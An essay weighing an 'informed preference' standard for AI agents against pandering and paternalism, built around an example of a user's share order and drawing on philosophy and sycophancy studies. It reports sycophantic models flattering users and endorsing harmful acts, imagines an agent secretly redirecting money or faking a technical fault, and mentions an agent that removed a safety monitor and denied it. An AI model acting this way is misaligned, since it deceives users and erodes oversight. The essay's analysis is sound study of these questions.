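# Serving users' informed preferences as an alternative to pandering and paternalism

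## Two ways of failing a user, and a proposal to avoid both

The informed-preference standard is a proposal that an AI assistant should do what its user would want if the user knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, even when the user asks for something else. It is a response to two failures. An assistant that simply gives people what they ask for will sometimes help them make mistakes. One that acts on its own view of their good takes decisions out of their hands.

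Both failures do more harm when the assistant can act as well as talk. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants as artificial agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Such an agent can move money or cancel a contract, so the user can't simply ignore its wrong guess about what they want, as they could ignore a bad paragraph. The user's expectations can also rest on a false belief, and then it is unclear what acting in line with them requires.

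A user's actual preference is what they want now, as they state it or as their choices show it. Their informed preference is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and made no reasoning errors. The two are usually the same. For example, someone who asks for a table at seven would still want one then if they knew more, so the informed-preference standard matters only in cases where the two differ.

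### Dana's order

Dana tells her AI agent to put $20,000 of her savings into shares of the company she works for. She expects the company to grow and feels loyal to it. The agent has read in a public filing that the company may default on a loan. Dana doesn't know about the filing.

The filing is evidence against Dana's expectation of growth. Her other reason for the purchase, loyalty, isn't a prediction that a filing could disprove, though it might matter less to her once she saw how much money she could lose. The firm warns only that it *may* default, and some firms that issue such warnings recover. So the agent has important information that Dana lacks, but it can't be sure that the shares will fall, and it has even less basis for predicting how she would take the news.

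A pandering agent buys the shares without mentioning the filing, and perhaps compliments Dana on her commitment to the firm. A paternalistic agent decides that a large bet on a shaky employer is bad for her, so it puts the money into a diversified fund instead, or leaves the order unfilled and blames a technical fault. An agent that serves her informed preference tries to work out what she would tell it to do if she had read the filing and thought it through.

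The third agent should first tell Dana about the filing. If she reads it and still wants the shares, the agent buys them, since her preference is now informed, or close to it. If she is on a flight and the order has to go in before the market closes, or if she replies that she doesn't want to hear about it, the agent has to estimate what she would want if she were informed. That depends on how she would read a default warning, how much she would risk out of loyalty, and whether she has noticed that she could lose her job and her savings together if the firm failed. The estimate might favour a smaller purchase, or waiting until she lands. It might also favour the full $20,000, and an agent that follows the standard would then buy the shares even if its own analysis rated them a poor investment.

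### Pandering

Pandering means giving people what they now want or approve of despite having reason to think their preference rests on a mistake. An agent that had never seen the filing would also buy Dana's shares, but that would be ordinary obedience, because the agent would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Much of the research on pandering concerns elected officials. Snyder (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, describes how Earl Warren, the governor of California, faced a hard re-election fight in 1950 and proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear that they did not belong to the Communist party. Polls showed that a frightened public wanted the law. But Warren had denounced a similar oath for university staff seven months earlier, and his later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

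*The Politician and the Judge*, a 2004 paper by the economists Maskin and Tirole, models why officials behave this way. An official chooses between two actions and knows which is better for the voters. The voters don't know, but they think one is more likely to be right, which makes it the popular one. The official cares about both her legacy and staying in office. If she cares enough about office and the voters won't learn before the election whether she chose well, she always takes the popular action, but she takes the better one if they are likely enough to find out. Maskin and Tirole define the better action as the one voters would favour if they knew more, so an official who panders in their model goes against the voters' informed preferences.

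Language models pander through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them against the evidence. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes how MIT researchers split it into a numerical kind, where the model shifts its answer towards the user's belief, and a verbal kind, which consists of reassurance and a flattering tone. An agent would show the numerical kind if it raised its growth forecast for Dana's firm because Dana sounded hopeful. The verbal kind is less clearly a fault. The MIT researchers suspect that some people take in advice better when it is given kindly, and an agent could tell Dana about the loan gently without pandering to her. Agents can also pander while carrying out tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of how agents fail at delegated tasks, includes a category called "agreement bias", where the agent defers to a user's stated preference even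 when the evidence indicates that it is wrong.

A well-documented case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using each week. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". In a second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

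OpenAI's second statement discusses the cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

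This is the company's own diagnosis, and it is tentative about which change did the damage. Still, the situation looks a lot like the election in which voters learn nothing before they vote, because a user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading advice, long before anyone can tell whether it was good.

### Paternalism

Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for it: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that the act will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good. The agent that quietly moves Dana's money into a fund meets all three. An agent that openly declines to place the order is a harder case because Dana can still go to another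 broker, and Dworkin finds the interference condition the hardest to define.

Withholding information can also count as interference if the person has a right to it, as when a doctor hides a diagnosis from a patient. So an agent's silence about the filing is paternalistic if it is meant to spare Dana worry, and pandering if it is meant to keep her pleased.

Dworkin also separates weak paternalists, who would interfere only when people choose means that defeat their own ends, from strong paternalists, who would also interfere when the ends themselves are mistaken. A weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float to the ground. If he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist would stop him. The informed-preference standard makes nearly the same distinction, since it calls for correcting Dana's belief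 about the firm's prospects but leaving her loyalty alone. This similarity is one reason to ask whether the standard avoids paternalism or is a mild form of it.

It can be hard to tell which side of the line a piece of advice falls on. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people cede judgement to language models in real conversations, offers a usable test, which is whether the AI introduces "a value premise the user hasn't endorsed" or reflects values the user has already expressed. "The firm may default on a loan" passes because it is a statement of fact, but "Loyalty is no reason to buy a share" passes only if Dana has said something similar herself.

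### Why each way of working tends towards its own failure

Political theorists have long distinguished two kinds of representative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, a delegate follows the expressed preferences of the people represented, while a trustee follows their own understanding of the best action to pursue. A delegate whose constituents are mistaken acts on the mistake, since the role doesn't require anything else, and this is how following instructions turns into pandering. A trustee can correct the mistake, but only by substituting their own judgement for the constituents', and the role doesn't define where correcting people's facts becomes correcting their aims.

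In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models vote on public policy for a hundred invented Americans, both as delegates and as trustees. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how well a yes and a no would serve that person in the short and the long run, and voted for whichever scored higher. When long-run interests were weighted more heavily, support for limiting carbon emissions, which experts largely agree on, rose from 75% under the delegate to nearly 100% under the trustee. Support for more immigration, which has no such consensus, rose from 59% to 92%, and the models favour more immigration by default when they aren't representing anyone. For Republican profiles, 19% of delegate votes on the contested questions matched the model's default position, compared with almost 62% of trustee votes.

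Because the voters were invented, the experiment cannot show whether the trustee votes served anyone's interests. But it does give a reason to worry about where a model gets its idea of a person's long-term good. An agent trying to protect Dana might well apply its own attitude to risk.

Developers say they want to avoid both failures. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that by helpfulness they do not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". They also want Claude to care for users without being paternalistic. They ask it to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing, and leave the balance largely to its judgement. But their example of respecting autonomy sides with the user. If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees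 with, Claude can voice its concerns but should attempt the fix as asked. OpenAI similarly wants its models to help users make "their own best decisions", giving critical feedback where appropriate without steering them towards an agenda.

### Six things an assistant could serve

"Do what the user wants" can mean several things, and Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. The table lists them, with a guess at what each would mean for Dana. The informed-preference standard is the fourth.

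| Target | What the assistant does | Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Buys $20,000 of the shares |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means by the instruction | Buys them, and fills in details she left out, such as which account to use |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Goes by how she has handled money before |
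| **Informed preferences (the standard)** | What the user would want if rational and informed | Does what she would ask for had she read the filing |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | Probably buys a diversified fund, whatever she would say |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Also considers people other than Dana |

An assistant that serves Dana's instructions, intentions or revealed preferences is guided by Dana as she is, and she has not read the filing. If it serves her interest instead, its actions no longer depend on what she would want. If it serves her informed preferences, it is guided by what a hypothetical, informed Dana would want. Gabriel thinks this last approach would avoid many errors of information and reasoning but would not rule out harmful aims, and he ends up preferring an approach based on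 moral principles.

People who agree that pandering and paternalism are both failures still disagree about this remedy. They disagree about who gets to construct the informed self, and whether there is any definite fact about what she would want. Political scientists face the same problem when they estimate how citizens would vote if they knew more. Another dispute is whether an agent that is confident of Dana's informed preference may nudge or mislead her towards it. A third is whether even a correct estimate would entitle the agent to act against what she said. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises a similar question about when, if ever, an AI system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to decide.

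## The case for serving informed preferences

The argument for the informed-preference standard starts from why people choose things. Someone who buys shares to make money doesn't care about the shares as such, and would gladly own something else that made more. The argument runs in four steps:

1. People choose most options as a means to some end, because they believe the option will serve it.
2. If the belief is false, the option may not serve the end. The person then gets what they asked for without getting what they wanted it for.
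3. Someone who corrects the belief and keeps the end fixed can look for an option that does serve it.
4. That option leaves the person better off by their own lights, because the end was theirs all along.

One of Dana's goals is to make her savings grow. If her firm is likely enough to default on its loan, buying its shares is a bad choice by her own standard. Her other reason for buying is loyalty, which the filing doesn't refute. But she may think her money will help the company through a hard time, and the agent can check that belief. When someone buys existing shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller, not the company. So the agent may have reason to tell her about both the default risk and where her money would go.

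The best-known example of the argument is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), where a man is about to cross a bridge that others have found to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". The man wants to step onto the bridge only because he wants to get across and thinks it will hold, so stopping him is consistent with his aim of crossing safely.

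Mill lets the bystander use force only because there is no time for a warning and the bridge is certain to fail. If there is only a risk, Mill holds that nobody but the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth it, so others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think. Dana's firm *may* default, so on Mill's view her agent should tell her and leave the decision with her. Mill's example is also an easy one because hardly anyone wants to fall into a river, so the bystander needs no special knowledge of this traveller, while Dana's agent would need to know a good deal about her.

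### How the standard would avoid both failures

A pandering agent succeeds as soon as the user is pleased. Under the informed-preference standard, Dana's pleasure at seeing her order filled does not count if it depends on her not knowing about the loan. The agent would also serve her by mentioning the filing, even if hearing about it annoyed her.

To avoid paternalism, the standard requires the agent to provide facts and let Dana choose the goals. The agent would therefore have to place the full order if Dana still wanted it after learning the facts.

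In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) makes a more modest claim. Sunstein is a legal scholar who, with the economist Richard Thaler, made the case for nudges, which steer people by means such as warnings, reminders and default options while leaving them free to choose otherwise. He compares nudges to a GPS device, which picks the route to a destination the driver has chosen, on the assumption that it can find the way better than the driver can. He calls this a paternalism of means, not ends. The economist Robert Sugden had objected that part of the approach was "straightforwardly paternalistic". Sunstein replied that he and Thaler openly embrace a mild paternalism, and that their "as judged by themselves" test is meant to limit it, not to rebut the charge.

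That also seems the right way to state the claim for the informed-preference standard. The standard rules out choosing people's ends for them but allows some interference with their choice of means, much like Dworkin's weak paternalism. How objectionable that interference is depends on what the agent does with its better knowledge. A driver can ignore a GPS route, but couldn't if the device also controlled the steering.

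### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's test is that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In the simplest cases, the person already has a goal and the nudge helps them reach it. Sunstein imagines Luke, who has heart disease and forgets his pills, and is glad when his doctor texts to remind him. Meredith wants to lose weight and starts choosing lighter meals once restaurants have to list calories. Her case fits the four-step argument exactly because the label corrects her beliefs about a dish without changing her goal.

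The test of informed preferences is harder to apply to problems of self-control. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits when the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets. He may have known all the facts about smoking for years, so more information or better reasoning might not change what he wants. The nudge still passes the test because Ted wanted to stop before he saw the pictures and is glad that he did.

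Sugden doubted that people commonly admit to problems of self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control. He calls the result preliminary, and the wording probably raised the figure, because the question began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue.

The test doesn't work well when people have no settled preference beforehand. Suppose Mary's health insurer enrols her in a cheap plan with thin coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If she had started in the expensive plan with better coverage, she would have liked that one just as much. She judges herself better off either way, so the insurer can't use her judgement to decide which plan to make the default. Sunstein suggests looking directly at people's welfare in such cases, or at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively.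 Both are sensible ways to set a default, but neither relies on Mary's own judgement.

### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein (2024) applied these ideas to AI in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, and he has developed the proposal since. A choice engine is an AI system that recommends options to a consumer. It takes account of what that consumer cares about and makes up for missing information and common errors of judgement. He thinks such engines could save people money and time and improve their health and safety.

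The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*, a report on a talk by Sunstein, describes how a choice engine might help someone buy a car. Buyers often don't know a car's long-term costs or its effect on the environment. They also tend to be optimistic about their own impact, stick with what they have, and give too much weight to today's price. The engine would base its suggestion on long-term costs or emissions and fit it to the buyer's priorities, and the buyer would be free to ignore it. For example, it could suggest a relatively efficient petrol model to someone with no interest in an electric car.

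Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, connects the proposal to an old defence of free choice. Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek defended free choice partly because people know their own circumstances better than any outsider does. A ban or a tax treats all drivers alike, whereas a personalised engine could adapt to each driver and still leave the decision to them. *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay that argues such engines would weaken people's judgement, quotes the phrase central to Sunstein's paper, that the engines should steer people towards what they would choose if "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". This is nearly the informed-preference standard, but removing biases can mean more than correcting errors of reasoning. A person who takes $10 today over $20 in a month may be making a mistake, or may just want the money now.

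The case for steering people's choices depends on who is choosing. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein argues that nudges often do better than bans and mandates when people differ, because each person can opt out of a nudge that doesn't suit them. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the case for compulsion gets stronger. If people differ but are well informed and free of bias, he thinks it makes a great deal of sense to leave them alone.

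Choice engines might also go beyond the informed-preference standard by taking account of costs that fall on other people. Sunstein suggests in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that they might nudge consumers to consider those costs too, or even require it. A driver who knows all about emissions and doesn't care has an informed preference for the cheaper, dirtier car. An engine that pushes the cleaner one on him may be doing good, but it isn't serving that preference.

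Sunstein concedes that whoever runs an engine may be badly informed, or may be self-interested and exploit people's ignorance or biases. He adds that an engine could deceive or manipulate its users, and that the AI may show behavioural biases of its own. The Regulatory Review reports his warning that "coarse" engines, which don't adapt to the individual, could repeat the failures of older mass campaigns. He proposes legal safeguards. These would have to prevent a lot of misuse, because an engine that can identify which buyers fixate on the sticker price is as useful to a car dealer as to the buyer.

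The freedom to decline protects people best when the engine makes a recommendation and waits for their decision. Dana can read a recommendation and reject it. But if her agent has to act while she is on a flight, she can object only afterward, when the share price may have moved. So this freedom, the most reassuring feature of Sunstein's proposal, applies only partly to agents that act for people.

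### Whether approval is a good enough guide

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew suggests that users' approval doesn't track their informed preferences. If it did, developers could train on ratings without estimating what an informed user would want. Three studies from 2026 provide more systematic evidence of this mismatch, although they measured what users liked, not what they would have liked if they had known more.

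*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people. The prompts included 3,027 requests for everyday advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature.

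Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The flattery could be hard to spot. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

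Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or disapproved. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and about 10% less willing to make amends. The imagined quarrels produced larger effects. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more inclined to return to the AI that wrote them. According to Stanford, they judged the two kinds of AI equally objective.

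It doesn't follow that informed users would have preferred the criticism. The Reddit voters were judging conduct, and a person can reasonably disagree with strangers' disapproval even after learning of it. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which comes closer to a gap in information, but that result was exploratory. The experiments compared support with disapproval and had no neutral condition, and people may dislike disapproval whether or not it is deserved. All the participants were in the United States, and the models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, which newer models have since surpassed.

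In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere studied ordinary use by having language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076%. Milder cases were concentrated in personal subjects, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

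The finding about approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values, but it was still above average where users had come to believe something false.

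Of the available evidence, this contrast comes closest to the informed-preference standard. People who realised something had gone wrong seem to have withdrawn their approval, while people who hadn't realised went on giving it. Part of the contrast comes from the method, though, because the classifier often identified the harmful judgements and actions by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The ratings also came only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

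*Who's in Charge?* also allows that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer. If so, some users would want the model to decide for them even after learning everything relevant, and under the informed-preference standard it should do so.

Developers rarely train on raw ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how much people are predicted to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and used the model to select the best of up to 32 answers to each. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the selected reply was disempowering, so the preference model didn't worsen the problem, as thumbs-up ratings might, but it didn't correct it either.

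Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and compared how accurate and popular each version was. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. A fourth got no such instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up correct 82% of the time, the version without instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Without that pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

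Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accurate version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The accurate version also came last for satisfaction. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users most of the time.

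Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they never observed anyone preferring a wrong answer to a right one. They also didn't separate people's reactions to disagreement from their reactions to the model's tone. If people mostly objected to the tone, an agent following the informed-preference standard could correct Dana gently and keep her approval. In a further experiment, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the final drafts were about equally good, with no detectable benefit from using the more accurate version.

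These studies make a good case against treating approval as the goal. They support serving informed preferences less strongly, because someone who thinks an assistant should serve users' interests, or should just tell them the truth and then obey, could cite the same figures. A better test would be to ask users for their verdict once they knew more, which is the idea behind training on ratings that people give in hindsight.

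### Ends that information doesn't change

Gabriel doubts informed preferences because they can include harmful aims. He bases this doubt on the philosopher David Hume's view that someone can have full information, reason soundly about means, and still pursue any end at all. Suppose Dana reads the filing and sees a chance to ruin a colleague she hates by persuading him to put his savings into the firm. Her plan depends on her knowing about the loan, so the agent has no mistake to correct.

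Some philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, would answer that a rational person must also choose ends worth having. On this view, someone who spends his life counting blades of grass, harming his health and relationships, is irrational even if he knows exactly what he is doing. If the informed self had to be rational in this stronger sense, it might never want to ruin a colleague. Gabriel advises against relying on this view because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires particular ends and, if so, which ones. Relying on it would also make the standard paternalistic, since whoever decided which ends were worthwhile would be choosing Dana's ends for her.

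Gabriel concludes that an agent serving informed preferences may still need limits on what it can do, and those limits must come from something other than the user's preferences. *Who's in Charge?* needed such limits even to measure whether AI empowers people. It excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because a model shouldn't empower those users. For people in acute crisis, it put immediate safety ahead of empowerment.

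A defender of the standard can easily accept a limit on harming others. Mill himself held that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, and an agent that won't help Dana ruin her colleague is protecting him, so its refusal isn't paternalistic. A limit on self-harm is much harder to accept. If Dana understood everything and still wanted to ruin herself, an agent that stopped her for her own good would be overriding her ends, which is strong paternalism. Even if it only refused to help, it would still be putting its own view of her good ahead of her informed preference. A defender has to allow some of this in extreme cases or accept that the agent should help her ruin herself.

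## Rival views: follow the user's decision, or the duties of a role

Under the informed-preference standard, an agent works out what Dana would decide if she had read the filing. A simpler proposal, called the inform-and-obey view here, is to tell her what the filing says and then do what she decides.

As long as the agent can reach Dana and she reasons sensibly, both proposals lead to the same purchase. They can lead to different actions if she reads the filing and replies that companies like hers never fail. Her reasoning is wrong, so her informed preference may still differ from her order. An inform-and-obey agent tells her that such companies do fail and buys the shares if she insists, whereas an agent that follows the informed-preference standard has a reason not to buy them.

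Other critics think both proposals give too much weight to what users want. They would judge an assistant by the duties of its role, as people judge a doctor or an accountant.

### Berlin on the "real" self

The best-known warning against acting for a hypothetical self comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. It distinguishes negative liberty, the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, being one's own master. Most people would agree that an addict lacks some positive liberty. But Berlin saw that the idea could be misused, because thinkers had divided each person into a "real" self, rational and far-sighted, and an everyday self driven by passing desires. Anyone who claimed to know what the real self wanted could then ignore what people said they wanted, or even coerce them, while insisting that those people were free.

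Berlin accepted that it can be right to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that they aren't being coerced, since they have really willed it. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

Berlin's distinction suggests, contrary to Mill, that the bystander at the unsafe bridge does interfere with the traveller's liberty, and is right to. This matters in practice because a bystander who interferes, rather than only doing what the traveller wanted, has to justify it by showing that the danger was serious and that there was no time for a warning.

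Suppose Dana orders $20,000 of shares and her agent buys only $5,000. The agent makes the mistake Berlin described if it reports that it carried out her wishes, but not if it reports that it departed from her order, explains why, and tells her how to buy the rest. So a defender of the informed-preference standard can accept Berlin's point by treating an informed preference as a possible reason to override someone, and never as that person's consent. The defender must then admit that following the standard sometimes means overriding people, as Sunstein admits that nudging is mildly paternalistic.

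Berlin was also thinking of much larger idealizations. In his lecture, the real self tended to merge with a nation, a class or universal reason. Dana would still be recognisably herself after reading one document, so the danger is smaller, though it grows with every further change the agent makes to its picture of her.

### Sugden on the inner rational agent

The economist Robert Sugden, who called Sunstein's approach paternalistic, also criticised the psychology behind it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), written with Infante and Lecouteux. Behavioural economists had found that people's choices depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as which dish a cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. Many concluded that policy should serve the preferences people would have without such errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden replied that this treats a human being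 as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

A man might take the cake when the cake is in front and the fruit when the fruit is. Neither choice has to be a mistake, since he may have found the nearer dish more tempting each time. He couldn't work out which one he "really" prefers by reasoning better, and an adviser who tells him the answer is giving him a preference he didn't have.

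This objection is much stronger against removing biases than against adding facts. We can tell that Dana hasn't read the filing without assuming she has an inner rational agent. The objection is harder to answer when the agent serving her predicts how she would weigh the news, because her reaction might depend on whether she hears that the firm may default or that it will probably pay.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes valuing people's opportunities. He argues that people want to be able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable, and that they can regard their choices as their own without claiming that each was the best one. Economists should therefore advise individuals about what they can achieve, instead of imagining a benevolent planner who chooses for them. On this view, Dana's agent would mention that she could buy fewer shares or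 wait a week, and then place whichever order she picks. If the firm fails, she may regret the purchase, but she can still regard it as her own choice.

### Choosing as practice

Both arguments so far concern a single decision, but another concerns what happens to people who let a machine decide for many years. Mill thought that judgement is like a muscle that people exercise only when they make a choice. The Cosmos Institute essay uses this against Sunstein. Sunstein takes from Mill the point that people know their own circumstances best, but on the essay's reading, Mill cares more about how making choices shapes a person. A woman who accepts an engine's advice on a car may get a better car, but she gets no practice in judgement if she never weighs the options herself.

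The essay predicts a spiral in which deferring makes people worse at judging, which makes it more sensible for them to defer. They would keep the right to refuse the engine's advice but lose the skill to know when they should. A dishonest engine could also exploit them more easily, because they would have formed the habit of trusting a good one.

Its evidence comes mainly from learning and skilled work. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without it. In the same experiment, a second version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. This suggests dependence comes from how a tool helps, though a finding about solving equations may not apply to deciding what to do with one's savings.

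The philosopher Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people face two dangers. Without AI help, they may face more complicated decisions than they can handle, and so lose agency, the ability to act effectively. With the wrong kind of help, they get what he calls "autocomplete for life" and lose autonomy, because the priorities that guide their lives no longer come from them.

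Sunstein defends nudging on the grounds that nobody can avoid it. An employer must either enrol staff in a pension by default or not, and either way some will keep the default. Koralus agrees that choices always have a context but denies that someone always plans it. Many old cities grew without a planner, and calling their streets "urban planning" would make the term meaningless. He adds that many choices turn out about the same however they are framed.

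His deeper worry is that nudges keep people from learning. A default pension may suit most workers today, but people who have never had to think about pensions will adapt badly if conditions change. An AI system involved in most of a person's decisions would spread this problem across their life. It would also filter out options that scored poorly under its model of the world, so the user would rarely find out when that model was wrong. And if it nudged everyone differently, people would have no shared experience to complain about, which would make its designers harder to hold to account.

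Koralus also asks who would control such a system. He reports that warning labels on sugary drinks do little for people with poor self-control, and have more effect on people who don't need them and dislike them. He doubts that anyone would buy an agent that showed them gruesome warnings they hated, so he suspects that personalised nudges of this kind would need central control. His doubt goes a little too far, since Ted, the smoker who was glad of the pictures on his cigarette packets, might well buy one.

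Instead of nudging, Koralus proposes agents that work more like Socrates, asking questions that help people think and keeping the complexity manageable. Dana's agent might ask how she would pay her rent if she lost her job in the month the shares collapsed. If the question changes her mind, the new view is more her own than one produced by a clever default. But questions can also steer people, as this one might, because its answer is fairly obvious.

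Supporters of the argument from practice tend to overlook that its premise, that choosing is good for people, is itself a view about their good. Someone may fully understand that studying cars would make her a better judge of them and still prefer to spend the weekend with her children. An agent that made her choose the car herself for the sake of her character would be paternalistic. The argument gives people a reason to keep some decisions for themselves, and developers a reason to make that easy, but it doesn't show that an agent should refuse to decide when a user asks it to.

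### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is an unusually detailed practical version of the inform-and-obey view. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five main values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

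*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec passage that bears most directly on informed preferences. In it, OpenAI rejects a model that only follows instructions literally or aims at immediate approval, because it would fail in cases its users didn't anticipate. OpenAI also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which risks "paternalism or worse". GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

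That last instruction is close to Berlin's complaint. Yet the Spec still relies on the informed self. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, which requires estimating what they would think. Telling users "what matters" requires a similar estimate. Dana's firm has published thousands of facts about itself, and the agent picks out the loan because it would probably affect her decision. Choosing which facts to mention also influences her. So under the inform-and-obey view, the agent still has to estimate informed preferences, but it uses the estimates to decide when to speak, and a wrong one leads to an unnecessary question rather than a trade Dana didn't want.

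OpenAI's rules for agents make the view more practical. The *Model Release Notes* describe a principle from September 2025 that an agent may act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, like a consultant with a contract. Under a companion principle, agents were to prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. With such an agreement, Dana could tell her agent in advance to hold any order over $10,000 if it finds serious bad news. If it then finds the filing while she is on a flight, it can wait without guessing what she would want.

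The user's decision is not final in every respect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, sets out a chain of command in which some root rules bind everyone, and OpenAI's instructions rank above developers', which rank above users'. Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps this order. A brokerage that builds an app on GPT can therefore limit what the agent does for Dana, even in ways she would reject if she knew about them.

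Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach the model little about hard cases. The angry email is an easy case too, because the model can ask the user, who usually loses little by waiting. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). A week before the update, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

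### What people want from advisers

In one study, people preferred an AI that only gave information, but wanted a recommendation from a human expert. This supports the inform-and-obey view for AI, though perhaps only for now. Since people wanted the expert's recommendation, they don't seem to object to recommendations in general. They may trust experts' judgement more, in which case their preference for an AI that only informs could fade as AI advice improves.

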